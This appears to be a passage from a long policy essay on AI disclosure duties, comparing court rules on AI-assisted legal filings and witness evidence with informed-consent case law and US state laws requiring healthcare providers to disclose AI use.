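| Information only: a warning or a reminder of existing duties | 19 | The Texas Business Court reminds filers that they are responsible for accuracy |

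About two-thirds of the survey's entries require disclosure, but the same can't be said of courts in general, because the survey omits courts without an AI rule and many entries are orders from a single judge. The categories are also somewhat unreliable. A county court in Ohio uses almost the same either/or certificate as Judge Starr, yet the survey classifies Starr's as disclosure and Ohio's as certification only. A lawyer can sign the Ohio certificate without revealing which of its two alternatives is true.

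The committee had used Harvey, an AI tool for lawyers, to extract and classify the rules. It disclosed this in a note at the front of the survey, adding that nobody had comprehensively reviewed the results and that mistakes were possible. The note is useful because it shows how much checking took place. Many court rules require less. The Federal Court of Canada requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any document with AI-generated content, but its sample wording is a single sentence stating that AI generated content in the document. Readers can't tell from that sentence whether AI wrote one paragraph or the whole document.

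Other judges want more detail. Several on the US Court of International Trade require filers to name the program and identify the text it drafted. Their main concern is confidentiality because the cases often involve business secrets, so filers must also certify that using the program exposed none. Some federal judges in northern California require lawyers to keep their prompts in case they become relevant. A court that later asks how a lawyer used AI could then check the prompts instead of relying on the lawyer's memory.

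The federal trial court for northern Texas requires anyone who files a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on the first page. Filing without the disclosure certifies that no part of the brief was prepared that way, so the rule works much like asking every filer whether they used AI. A lawyer who used it and forgot the notice has made a false statement to the court. That is a harsh result for an oversight, but it gives lawyers a reason to remember.

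In November 2023, the federal court in Hawaii issued an order requiring a declaration from anyone who relies on an "unverified source". The term covers both AI output and generic briefs that people write for pay without tailoring them to a case. The court noted that it sometimes received invented citations from human authors too. If the concern is unchecked material, a rule about unverified sources is probably better than one about AI use, though lawyers may find it harder to recognise an unverified source than to remember that they used a chatbot.

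Differences between judges' disclosure rules can be hard to follow. The survey lists three orders from the mortgage foreclosure section of the Cook County court in Illinois. Two require disclosure of any AI help, including with research, editing or analysing the other side's document. The third does not require parties to disclose AI use at all. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy is that courts should not require disclosure in a pleading.

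New York had the same problem on a smaller scale. A judge in Westchester County required filers to identify any portion that AI generated. A court in Niagara County also required the name of the tool and a certificate of human review. One in Chautauqua County required a human to check citations against print volumes or traditional legal databases. Part 161 does not expressly cancel such rules, but a judge who keeps one now goes against the court system's stated policy.

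### Why evidence is different

The Civil Justice Council consulted in February 2026 on rules that would vary by document. It proposed no declaration about AI for statements of case, which set out each side's claims, or for skeleton arguments, which summarise legal argument in writing. These documents would only have to name a lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. The Council worried that a fuller statement would raise more questions and cause delay, and that AI was becoming so common in legal software that people would struggle to tell when they had used it. It also mentioned Garfield Law, a regulated firm in England that uses AI to produce simple court documents, overseen by human lawyers. Named solicitors at the firm remain accountable, as the proposal would require.

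For witness statements at trial, the Council proposed that the lawyer should declare that AI had not generated the content or been used to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase what the witness said. AI transcription would still be allowed. Expert witnesses could use AI, but would have to name the tools and explain how they used them.

The distinction makes sense because a court checks argument and evidence in different ways. Anyone can test a legal argument without knowing who or what wrote it, because the cases are public and the reasoning can be judged on its merits. But a witness's account has value because it comes from that person's own knowledge, so a change in its wording can matter even if nobody has invented anything.

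Suppose the lease dispute goes to trial. The client tells her lawyer that she thinks the landlord agreed on the phone to let her leave early. An AI model tidies this into "the landlord agreed that I could leave early". The lawyer can check every case in the brief against a database, but not how sure the client was. If the client reads the statement quickly and signs it, the judge will see a more confident account than the one she gave her lawyer. A human lawyer can also overstate a client's certainty, and English rules already require statements to be in the witness's own words where practicable. AI makes it easier to overstate it by accident, because smoothing out hesitant language is one of its most common uses.

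Expert evidence is different because its value depends on the expert's method. If AI selected the documents or supplied part of the analysis, opponents who do not know this cannot properly question the expert about it. The Council cited a 2025 survey in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses said they had used AI in that role. It also cited *Kohls v. Ellison*, a US case in which an expert used AI to draft a report and accidentally submitted false information.

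The Council's final report appeared at the end of October 2026 and kept the same basic division. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), witnesses of fact should have to declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. Experts should have to give enough detail about their use of AI for the court and the other side to test the evidence. The working group stressed that it was concerned with the result of using AI rather than the use itself. This gives witnesses some room to correct grammar with AI, but people will disagree about when rewording a sentence changes its substance.

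The Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the Civil Justice Council rejected general duties on lawyers to declare AI use in their arguments and to identify their tools. The Council had worried in its interim report that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would have to turn these recommendations into a practice direction, but some judges may act sooner. In early November, So (2026) reported in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* an instruction to experts in line with the Council's recommendation.

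New York's Advisory Committee also distinguished evidence from briefs. It saw no useful purpose in disclosing AI use in a brief, but its subcommittee on evidence concluded that lawyers should tell the court and the other side, as early as practicable, if they plan to introduce evidence that AI generated or enhanced. Lawyers should also disclose any AI tools that their experts used to form an opinion. Those who fail to disclose could face sanctions, a mistrial or the exclusion of the evidence.

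Courts disagree about how much AI help a witness can have. New South Wales requires affidavits and witness statements to state that AI did not generate their content. The Supreme Court of Singapore lets people use AI to write a first draft of an affidavit, but not to invent, embellish, strengthen or dilute evidence. Singapore's approach gives more help to people who write poorly or cannot afford a lawyer. But an AI draft can include things the witness would not have said, and both the witness and the court may fail to notice.

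### Is disclosure redundant?

The Advisory Committee argued that disclosure at filing serves no useful purpose for briefs and similar papers. If the signer reviewed the paper properly, it does not matter whether AI helped write it, and it would be unfair for a judge to distrust the paper because of AI. If the signer did not review it properly and it contains false material, the court can punish the signer whether or not AI was involved.

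Disclosure rules also have drawbacks. Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown questioned the need for them in a 2023 *Judicature* article, and Grossman later joined the committee. The committee cited the article when it described concerns about the growing number of federal orders. Lawyers struggle to keep track of the different requirements, many of which are vague or too broad, and the orders may discourage people from using tools that would save time and widen access to the courts. The committee agreed with these concerns.

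The argument is sound once everyone knows whether the signer checked the work. But a judge opening a new brief does not know this, and disclosure might help show which briefs need a closer look. The Illinois judge who adopted one of the first orders gave roughly this reason in January 2024, saying that disclosure would help the court confirm the accuracy of legal research. The judge also wrote that it was not meant to "trigger greater judicial scrutiny" of any brief. It is hard to see how disclosure could help the court confirm accuracy without leading to more scrutiny. Disclosure also stops helping a judge choose which briefs to check once most filings carry a notice.

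A more troubling objection to relying on existing duties is that lawyers kept filing fabricated citations while bound by them. The licensed lawyers in Charlotin's database all had a professional duty not to mislead a court. The committee itself called reports of such filings "surprisingly persistent". In *Ader v. Ader*, a 2025 New York case, the court sanctioned a lawyer who had left fictional citations uncorrected in one brief and again in the brief opposing sanctions. A general reminder of the duty might not have made that lawyer check, since the prospect of punishment did not.

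This shows that existing duties are not enough, but not that disclosure would work better. A lawyer too careless to look up a case may also forget to disclose, or may disclose and still not look it up. The certificate that many disclosure orders include is more promising. A lawyer who has to write "I have verified every citation" has a specific task to do and must answer for a false statement if they skip it. The committee preferred to let the signature imply the certificate, along with education about how AI fails. That spares careful lawyers some paperwork, but a busy lawyer can sign without thinking about what the signature means.

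A judge could require that certificate from everyone, without asking about AI. It would state that a person had looked up each cited case and confirmed that it supports the point it is cited for. This would cover human mistakes, avoid arguments over what counts as AI, and go further than New York's model rule, which covers only fabrication. New South Wales comes fairly close, requiring lawyers who used AI for written submissions to verify in the document that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant.

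Comparing courts with and without disclosure orders would help settle the matter, but a simple count of fabricated citations could mislead. Judges may adopt orders because they have already had trouble, so their courts could start with more fabrications. A disclosure might also prompt a judge to check more carefully and find errors that another court would miss, making the order look harmful when it was working. And the recent fall in Charlotin's quarterly count, which he mostly credits to better tools, would make any rule that took effect in 2026 look more effective than it was. A fair test would need to check a random sample of filings from both kinds of court, before and after the orders began.

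Relying on responsibility alone is hardest to justify for people who represent themselves. They have no licence to lose and often cannot tell whether a citation supports their argument. The committee found that courts mostly let them off with a warning, although a Missouri court dismissed one such person's appeal and imposed a $10,000 sanction. In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council thought that a declaration from these litigants might at least alert the court to possible errors, but recognised that some would ignore the requirement. English judges can already ask them whether they used a chatbot and what checks they made, which may be the first they hear of the need to check.

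## Whether clients have a right to be told without asking

A judge who doubts a brief can order the lawyer to explain how they prepared it. A client has no such power, and will usually learn about AI use only by asking or because the professional mentions it. The main moral argument for making professionals mention it rests on autonomy, meaning people's ability to run their own affairs by their own values. It goes like this:

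1. People are entitled to information that is material to decisions about their own affairs.
2. A professional's use of AI is often material to such decisions.
3. People cannot ask about something they do not suspect.
4. So the professional must speak first.

Since AI use is only often material, the argument supports a duty to disclose some uses and not others.

Courts have tested these ideas most thoroughly in medicine, where doctors need a patient's informed consent before treatment. The cases concern risks to the body, so they do not bind a lawyer who sends a memo about a lease. But the judges had to decide whether an expert may wait for questions from someone who doesn't know what to ask, and clients of other professions often don't know what to ask either.

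### Why doctors cannot wait for questions

The leading American case is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk with back pain, agreed to spinal surgery without asking what it involved. His surgeon did not mention that it carried about a 1% risk of paralysis, because he believed such warnings might deter patients from surgery they needed. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, the surgeon told her it was no more serious than any other. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches nine years later.

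The court based the surgeon's duty to disclose on what the patient needed to know to decide, so Canterbury's failure to ask did not defeat his claim. It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding about the treatment. The court sent the case back for a new trial.

In *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (1985), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, declined to recognise a general right to be told of risks without asking. Mrs Sidaway's operation for persistent pain carried a less than 1% risk of damaging her spinal cord. Her surgeon warned her about nerve damage but not about the spinal cord, and there was no evidence that she had asked about risks. The operation left her severely disabled. She lost her case, largely because the expert witnesses agreed that a responsible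 body of neurosurgeons would have given the same limited warning.

Lord Diplock thought that "unsought information" about risks could only put patients off treatment they needed. Patients who wanted to know more could ask, and the doctor would tell them. Lord Bridge said that a doctor whose patient asks specifically about risks must answer "both truthfully and as fully as the questioner requires". He also thought a judge could sometimes find that any prudent doctor would have warned of a grave risk without being asked. Otherwise, medical opinion would mostly settle what doctors had to volunteer, and patients who wanted to know more had to ask.

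Thirty years later, the UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) showed how badly this could work. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. She told her obstetrician more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The obstetrician testified that she would have explained the risk if Montgomery had asked "specifically about exact risks", but had not volunteered it because she thought most women would then choose a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby did get stuck, and was born with severe disabilities. The Scottish courts ruled against Montgomery, partly because they did not count a general worry as a question.

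The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision and gave three reasons why the law should not make patients ask. The people who most need information about a risk are those who know least about it, which also makes them the least able to ask. Judges would also have to draw fine lines between questions and expressions of concern. And most patients feel at least somewhat intimidated by their doctors. Doctors must therefore take reasonable care to make sure patients know about material risks and reasonable alternatives.

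The court drew on *Rogers v Whitaker*, a 1992 decision of the High Court of Australia, for its definition of a material risk. The patient was already blind in one eye, faced a risk of losing the sight of the other, and had asked anxiously about risks. The High Court held that a risk is material if a reasonable patient would care about it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. It also found it odd that Lord Bridge's approach let medical opinion decide what a doctor must disclose, yet treated a patient's question as making a difference.

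The reasons in *Montgomery* apply quite well to the client with the lease problem. She may have no idea that a model drafted her memo. If she remarks on how fast it arrived, she is much like Montgomery worrying about her baby's size. She has noticed something but doesn't know what to ask. She may also feel that asking about AI would mean accusing her lawyer of cutting corners.

### Whether the method matters

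These patients all wanted to know about the risks of a treatment, whereas a client who wants to know about AI use wants to know how someone did the work. Consent law gives people a much more limited right to that kind of information.

The closest cases concern a surgeon's own experience, and the two that Cohen (2020) describes in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* point in different directions. In one, *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a patient became quadriplegic after surgery on a brain aneurysm. She had asked the surgeon about his experience, and he had said he had operated on comparable aneurysms "dozens" of times, although hers was of a more difficult kind. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a reasonable patient would have considered his limited experience material. Cohen finds it hard to tell whether she would have won if she had never asked.

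In *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001), a Pennsylvania court rejected an informed-consent claim even though the patient had asked about the surgeon's qualifications and received a misleading answer. The court suggested she might sue for fraud instead. Most American courts agree that only information about the procedure itself is material, so surgeons need not volunteer their record.

Neither case gives much support to a client who never asks. But in *Kokemoor*, the surgeon's inexperience mattered because it affected the comparative risk of having the operation. By the same reasoning, AI use would be material when it changes the chance of a bad result. It would more easily be material for a memo that the lawyer barely read than for one that the lawyer rewrote.

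Cohen applies consent law to an example in which an AI system analyses a man's records and recommends surgery for prostate cancer over monitoring, and his doctor passes on the recommendation without mentioning the system. Cohen concludes that under existing US law the doctor would generally not be liable. About half the states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, and the rest require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would find material, but Cohen doubts that the choice of test often changes the answer. Cohen and Slottje still describe the law as uncertain in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent* (2024), and propose an approach based on shared decision-making.

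Whether clients have a right to be told without asking depends largely on what we compare the AI with. A doctor's recommendation may draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and experience with recent patients, and no court expects the doctor to list them. Cohen thinks most patients would find such a list odd. If an AI system is one more source like these, the doctor has no reason to single it out.

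Consulting a colleague is a harder comparison. Cohen imagines a young doctor who phones a senior mentor about a difficult case. The mentor rejects the young doctor's diagnosis and suggests another, which the doctor accepts without fully understanding why. Cohen is unsure whether the patient should be told about the call, but thinks the doctor is acting in the patient's interest if there is good reason to trust the mentor.

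The case for disclosure is strongest when someone other than the chosen professional does the work. Cohen thinks some courts might allow a claim if a patient books a famous diagnostician and a junior colleague makes the diagnosis without the patient knowing. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a 1983 New Jersey case, a patient said he had requested a particular surgeon, but two others from the same practice operated. The court held that patients have a right to know who will operate on them.

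AI-drafted text is often best compared to a junior colleague's draft. It is less like a textbook, which has the same words for every reader, because a model writes a new document for each client and may invent a case while doing so. Clients commonly accept that junior lawyers draft documents for senior ones to correct, and many would not expect to hear about each draft. But they do expect the person whose name is on the memo to have exercised their own judgment. The comparison therefore supports disclosure when the lawyer has only approved the model's work, and supports it much less when the lawyer has reworked it.

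Cohen takes a similar position for different reasons, arguing that the case for disclosure is stronger when the AI largely makes the decision, when a hospital uses it to save money at patients' expense, or when the doctor has no good grounds for trusting it. A doctor can have good grounds without understanding how the system works. Doctors prescribed aspirin without being able to explain how it worked, and they rely on a regulator's approval for many other drugs. A general chatbot that drafts legal advice has no comparable approval, so the lawyer has to check its work to have good grounds for trusting it.

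Whether a fact is material can also depend on the client. Cohen discusses a system that works less well for Black women because too few of them were in the mammogram data used to train it. Doctors might then have to inform the patients for whom it is less reliable. *Race in the Machine*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, goes further and argues for reforming informed consent so that people of colour learn when AI is managing their health, since the technology probably encodes centuries of unequal care.

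### When nearly all work uses AI

People learn little from a notice that work involved AI if nearly all work does. The D.C. Circuit made the related point in *Canterbury* that doctors need not mention dangers that people of average sophistication already know about, such as infection after surgery. Most lawyers now seem to use AI at work, so a client might soon be expected to know that her own lawyer probably does too, and she could then no longer say that she had no reason to ask.

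This objection is a good one against a label saying "we use AI", but it is much weaker against disclosure of what the AI did. Suppose two lawyers each send a client a memo about her lease. One used a model to correct the grammar, while the other had a model choose the arguments and then skimmed the result. Both used AI, but only the second memo gives the client a reason to pay for another opinion. Knowing that lawyers use AI doesn't tell her how it was used in her own memo, just as knowing that surgery carries a risk of infection doesn't tell a patient the infection rate at a particular hospital.

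Widespread use also makes it harder to find out what people consider material. Cohen points out that patients' views about AI will depend partly on how common they think it is, which depends on whether doctors have been disclosing it. After years of silence, clients may be shocked to learn how much professionals use AI, but they may stop caring if professionals disclose every use. A survey that found either attitude would not settle what professionals should have told people.

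### Whether telling people does any good

Few people would deny that clients are entitled to material information about their own affairs, but whether a legal duty to disclose gives it to them is more controversial. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made a broad case against such duties in their 2011 article *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. Cohen cites it for research showing that most patients don't understand what doctors tell them, even after careful efforts to explain, and that many who do understand are reluctant to use the information in their decisions.

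Disclosure can leave people worse informed. If a doctor mentions everything, patients may struggle to tell serious risks from trivial ones. A patient could learn nothing from signing a form like the one Cohen imagines, which states that the doctor consulted many inputs, including "supervised and unsupervised machine learning".

One reply is that some disclosures about AI, such as "A model drafted this memo, and I looked up every case it cites," are far easier to understand than the odds of a surgical complication. But the client still has to work out how much less, if at all, she should rely on the memo.

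Another reply is that bad disclosure is a reason to improve disclosure. The UK Supreme Court said that doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or routinely demanding a signature. They must hold a conversation the patient can follow. The court answered the complaint that doctors lack time for this by saying that a legal duty makes even hurried doctors pause. That is a fair answer for surgery, but such conversations would be a heavy burden for a lawyer who sends twenty short documents a week. Regulators can also check much more easily whether a firm sent a notice than whether the client understood it, so firms have an incentive to perfect the notice.

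Cohen defends disclosure differently, arguing that it may change the behaviour of the person disclosing even if the recipient understands none of it. A hospital that must tell patients about a tool may choose the tool more carefully. This could well be true, but it supports disclosure as a way to improve quality and doesn't show that the patient gains any control over the decision.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument undermines the hope that a standard notice will turn most clients into informed decision-makers, but it leaves the right to be told intact. People have a right to see their medical records even if most never look. A duty to disclose AI use is more likely to help clients decide if it produces a sentence about a particular document while they can still act on it.

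### Being told, being able to refuse and having an alternative

The conclusion of the autonomy argument is only that the professional must tell the client about AI use. A client may also want the right to refuse AI-assisted work and the right to have the work done another way. People often treat these three rights as one, but a client can have one without the others.

In her judgment in *Montgomery*, Lady Hale wrote that a pregnant woman cannot force her doctor to offer treatment that the doctor considers inappropriate, but she is entitled to the information she needs to take a proper part in the decision. Similarly, a lawyer who discloses AI use need not agree to work without it. If the client objects, their only option may be to hire someone else.

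That freedom means little if every other lawyer also uses AI. Cohen considers a future in which patients can refuse AI-assisted diagnosis only by going without a diagnosis. Cohen sees nothing wrong with this if AI really gives better results, because patients have no right to an outdated test just because they prefer it. In 2020 Cohen doubted that medicine would reach this point in the foreseeable future. It looks less remote now that most American physicians have some AI in their practice, although much of it handles paperwork.

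The comparison with outdated tests applies best to people who care only about results. It does not address principled objections to AI, which are like a vegetarian's objection to meat however well it is cooked. Still, a right to AI-free work would require some professionals to keep a slower method available, and someone would have to pay for it. Disclosure costs much less, and a duty to disclose can be justified without settling whether anyone has a right to AI-free work.

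Being told is useful even to a client who has no alternative. She can question the fee, ask the lawyer to recheck a section by hand, or get a second opinion before giving up her lease. But disclosure does not make poor work acceptable. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, call for bioethics to separate autonomy from beneficence (acting for the patient's good) and from justice. A hospital that gets a patient's consent to use an unreliable tool respects the patient's choice but may still give bad care.

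### The autonomy argument for waiting

Autonomy can also support a duty to disclose only on request:

1. People differ in how much they want to know about the way a professional works.
2. Those who care about AI can ask, and the professional must answer truthfully.
3. Those who don't care are spared information they do not want.
4. Professionals keep control of their methods unless a client takes an interest.
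5. So a duty to answer respects more people's choices than a duty to tell everyone.

There are good reasons to require disclosure only when a client asks. In the survey of freelancers' clients, more people thought disclosure unnecessary than expected it unprompted. A duty to answer truthfully also has firmer legal support than a duty to volunteer the information. Lord Bridge accepted a duty to answer but resisted a broader duty to warn, and Cohen thinks a patient whose doctor falsely denies relying on AI has one of the better claims available. The ABA's Opinion 512 requires lawyers to answer when asked.

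The professional's control over method also matters, because clients hire lawyers partly for their judgment about how to do the work, including which tools to use. A rule that requires disclosure of one tool but not others implies that the tool warrants special concern. Cohen compares such a rule to the special consent requirements that some legislatures impose before abortions, often to discourage them. If AI improves a doctor's recommendations, a notice about its use could harm patients by frightening them away from good advice.

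But under *Montgomery*, a patient who doesn't want to discuss medical risks must make that clear to the doctor. Under a duty to disclose on request, by contrast, silence counts as a wish not to know, even if the client has never thought about it. Lord Diplock defended his approach by imagining a judge as the patient, "a highly educated man of experience" who would ask whatever he wanted to know, but many clients are not like that.

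Suppose the client with the lease problem is an illustrator who believes that AI companies trained their models on her drawings without permission. She would never knowingly pay for advice that a model drafted, but it doesn't occur to her that a lawyer might use one, so she doesn't ask. The memo is accurate, and she follows it and pays the bill. Her lawyer hasn't lied and has complied with a duty to disclose on request. She probably has no claim under a rule like informed consent law either, because patients generally have to show that an undisclosed risk injured them. Yet she has lost a choice that mattered to her, and the duty to disclose was meant to protect such choices.

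A defender of the duty could say she should have guessed. That becomes more reasonable every year, and as an illustrator with strong views on AI, she is better placed to guess than most. But plenty of people who know AI can write a memo still assume their own lawyer wrote the one they paid for.

One could also argue that her objection is too unusual to build a rule around. Cohen imagines a patient who distrusts AI because it was involved in the accident that killed his brother, and notes that the legal test is what would matter to a reasonable person in his position. Even so, under the Australian test in *Rogers*, if the illustrator had mentioned her views while discussing the lease, her lawyer would know that she cares about AI and should tell her it was used. That would be a sensible addition to any duty to answer questions, but it can't help a client who keeps her opinions to herself.

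Professionals could instead ask clients whether they want to know about AI use. Cohen is sceptical of having doctors ask patients whether they want to hear how the doctor arrived at a recommendation. People can't easily tell whether they want information before they know what it is. It would be like hearing that many people were talking about you yesterday and having to decide whether you want to know what they said.

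The difficulty mostly disappears if the question mentions AI. A lawyer who asks "Would you like to know when we use AI in your work?" has already told the illustrator the fact she was missing. Clients who don't care can quickly say no, and the lawyer need not describe every tool. But the lawyer has to ask every client, including those who would never have raised the subject, so this arrangement still involves a small duty to speak first.

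## Medicine: notices by default, and exemptions for human review

Several American states now require healthcare providers to disclose their use of AI without being asked. The laws differ on whether a clinician's review of the AI's output removes that duty. California requires no notice for a message that a clinician has reviewed. Texas requires clinicians who use AI for diagnosis both to review the records it creates and to tell the patient. The Texas law therefore covers AI use that the patient doesn't see, which Utah's high-risk rule does not.

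### California: a notice on messages nobody has reviewed

California's AB 3030 took effect in January 2025. It applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about a patient's clinical information (California Legislature, *AB-3030 Health care services*, 2024). Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The law does not cover messages about scheduling or billing, according to JD Supra's *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI*.

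According to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024), the disclaimer must appear at the top of an email and throughout an online chat or video. In a phone call, the patient must hear it at the start and the end.

None of this applies if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" the message (code text reproduced in LegalFina's *Section § 1339.75*). Legislators added this exemption to the bill in June 2024, according to a Medical Board of California (2024) analysis supporting the bill.

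According to Duane Morris' *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI*, AB 3030 sets no penalty of its own. The state's medical boards can discipline doctors who break it, and clinics and hospitals face the usual enforcement against licensed facilities.

### Texas: disclosure even after review

Texas passed two laws in 2025. SB 1188, which took effect on 1 September that year, deals mainly with electronic health records. It allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they stay within their licence, no other law forbids the use, and they review all records the AI creates to the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also disclose the use to their patients.

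The statute sets out the disclosure duty in a single sentence, which doesn't specify when practitioners must tell patients or what wording they must use. HCH Lawyers' *New Texas Laws Require AI Disclosure* advises that the notice can be spoken or written. The statute also doesn't specify whether doctors must disclose each use of AI or can give all their patients one general notice. A doctor could argue that a sign in the waiting room is enough, though a patient wouldn't learn from it whether AI was used in her own diagnosis. Violations can lead to financial penalties, and repeat offenders can lose their licences, according to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*.

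HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, is broader. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires providers to tell patients or their representatives when they use AI in a healthcare service or treatment. Providers must give this notice by the date the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice may not use a "dark pattern", which AGG's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* defines as an interface that substantially undermines a user's ability to choose. The state attorney general enforces the Act, but must give the provider 60 days to fix a violation before taking enforcement action.

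A clinic could try to satisfy HB 149 by adding a paragraph to the forms that new patients sign. Spector-Bagdady and London call this kind of agreement "front-door consent". Patients would get the notice on time, but most would probably miss it, because the forms are so long that patients rarely read or understand them. A patient who objects can only go elsewhere for care.

### Therapy in Illinois, and California's vetoes

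Illinois requires consent as well as notice for some uses of AI in therapy. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025, therapists who want to use AI for notes or similar support work in a recorded or transcribed session must tell the client so in writing, state the purpose, and get the client's consent. AI may not conduct therapy itself, and it may draft treatment plans only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. That review doesn't remove the need for consent when a session is recorded or transcribed. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

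California nearly enacted a similar law under the same title. SB 903 passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), defined consent with unusual care. Patients would have had to agree by a clear act, which the therapist would document, and could have changed their minds later. Accepting general terms of use would not have counted as consent. Patients who refused to let AI record them would have kept their right to care.

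These provisions do not seem to have caused the veto. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by the physician Azra Bihorac, reports that Newsom objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions, but invited further work on the subject. A narrower bill about recording and consent might do better.

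Newsom signed AB 1979 on the same day. It requires health facilities and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to let clinicians exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care, and forbids them to have AI independently do clinical work that legally requires a licence. The ban on AI-written patient messages without a disclaimer is existing law, from AB 3030, as the bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) shows, although the summary on the same page suggests that it comes from the new Act. AB 1979 adds no requirement to notify patients and leaves the exemption for reviewed messages unchanged.

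### What counts as review

AB 3030 exempts a message from the disclaimer if a licensed or certified provider has "read" and "reviewed" it. The law firms' summaries mostly repeat this wording, which settles some cases. A nurse can approve a reply even if the patient wrote to the doctor, but a receptionist can't, because the reviewer must be a licensed or certified provider. If a provider clicks "send" without reading the draft, the message still needs a disclaimer.

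A quick read is harder to classify. If "reviewed" means more than "read", it should mean that the provider considered whether the message was right for this patient, which will often require checking the chart. But the exemption sets no minimum time and doesn't mention the chart, so a doctor who reads a draft for ten seconds and finds it sensible could plausibly claim to have reviewed it. Ten seconds may be enough for some messages, such as a reminder to fast before a blood test.

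Texas's SB 1188, as introduced, set a clearer standard. It required practitioners to review information from AI "to ensure the accuracy of the information for that patient" before entering it in the record. Because that wording stated the purpose of the review, a doctor who only checked the grammar would plainly have failed to comply. A later amendment replaced it with review to medical-records standards, which leaves more for the Texas Medical Board to decide.

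California's exemption is also hard to enforce. A patient who receives an AI-written message without a disclaimer has little reason to complain, because she probably wouldn't know that AI wrote it. A medical board that did investigate could ask the clinic for the software's logs, which may show how long the draft was open and whether anyone changed it. A doctor may have reviewed a draft without changing it, since some drafts need no changes. But a doctor who approved hundreds of drafts in a row, each within a few seconds, would have trouble claiming to have reviewed them.

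There is still a good argument for the exemption. Because reviewed messages carry no disclaimer, patients who see one can infer that probably no clinician checked the message, which is a useful warning. They couldn't infer this if every message written partly with AI carried a disclaimer. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone read the drafts, especially if they fear that a label will put patients off.

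The exemption hurts patients when the human review is poor. For example, a woman might write to her clinic because a new blood pressure tablet makes her dizzy. A model drafts a reply saying that dizziness is common at first and that she should keep taking the tablet. A nurse finds the draft reasonable and sends it, without noticing in the chart that the patient fell last month. The patient assumes that someone who knows about the fall has decided it doesn't matter. Had she known that software drafted the reply, she might have mentioned the fall again or phoned. The exemption also removes the instructions for reaching a human, which she could have used.

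A nurse working without AI could have made the same mistake. But writing a reply from scratch forces the nurse to think at least briefly about what to say to this patient, while approving a fluent draft does not. The clinic could tell the woman about both steps with almost no effort by adding a line such as "AI drafted this message and a nurse reviewed it." Patients could still tell this line apart from the warning on messages that nobody had checked.

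Clinicians also need time to review AI output and the freedom to disagree with it. AB 1979 may help when a draft contains a treatment recommendation, but its protections don't cover documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment. AB 2575, which Newsom also vetoed, would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding AI. According to the bill text on CalMatters, it would also have stopped defendants from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the system. Newsom objected that the retaliation rules would make the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, according to Nonalgorithmic. His veto message did not discuss the liability rule.

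### Why a scan is different

Reviewing an AI reading of a scan differs from reviewing a message to a patient, which a nurse can check sentence by sentence against the chart. If an AI system marks a suspicious spot on a scan, a radiologist can look closely at that spot. But if the system marks nothing, the radiologist can confirm the result only by reading the whole scan as though the system did not exist. A radiologist who sees the AI's result first may also find it hard to judge the scan independently.

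AI also plays a larger part in the decision here. A model that analyses a scan can affect whether anyone finds a tumour, not just how the patient hears about it, as with a drafted letter. The radiologist's signature is therefore a weaker reason to leave out a notice than a nurse's approval of a letter. The signature is a stronger reason if the radiologist reads the scan first and then uses the AI to check that reading.

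The statutes only partly reflect this difference. AB 3030 does not cover an AI reading of a scan because the reading is not a message to the patient. If AI also drafts the letter reporting the result, the letter needs no disclaimer once a provider has reviewed it, so a patient in California may never learn that AI took part in the diagnosis. In Texas, SB 1188 requires providers to tell the patient, however carefully the radiologist checked the reading. Italy's Law No. 132/2025 goes further. It requires providers to tell patients whenever they use AI in their care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of the legal and ethical issues.

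### Consent, notice or neither

A hospital may run dozens of AI tools, so a rule that required hospitals to disclose every tool would produce a very long notice. In a slide presentation, Platt (2026) cites federal figures showing that seven in ten US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, for purposes that can include forecasting missed appointments and disease progression.

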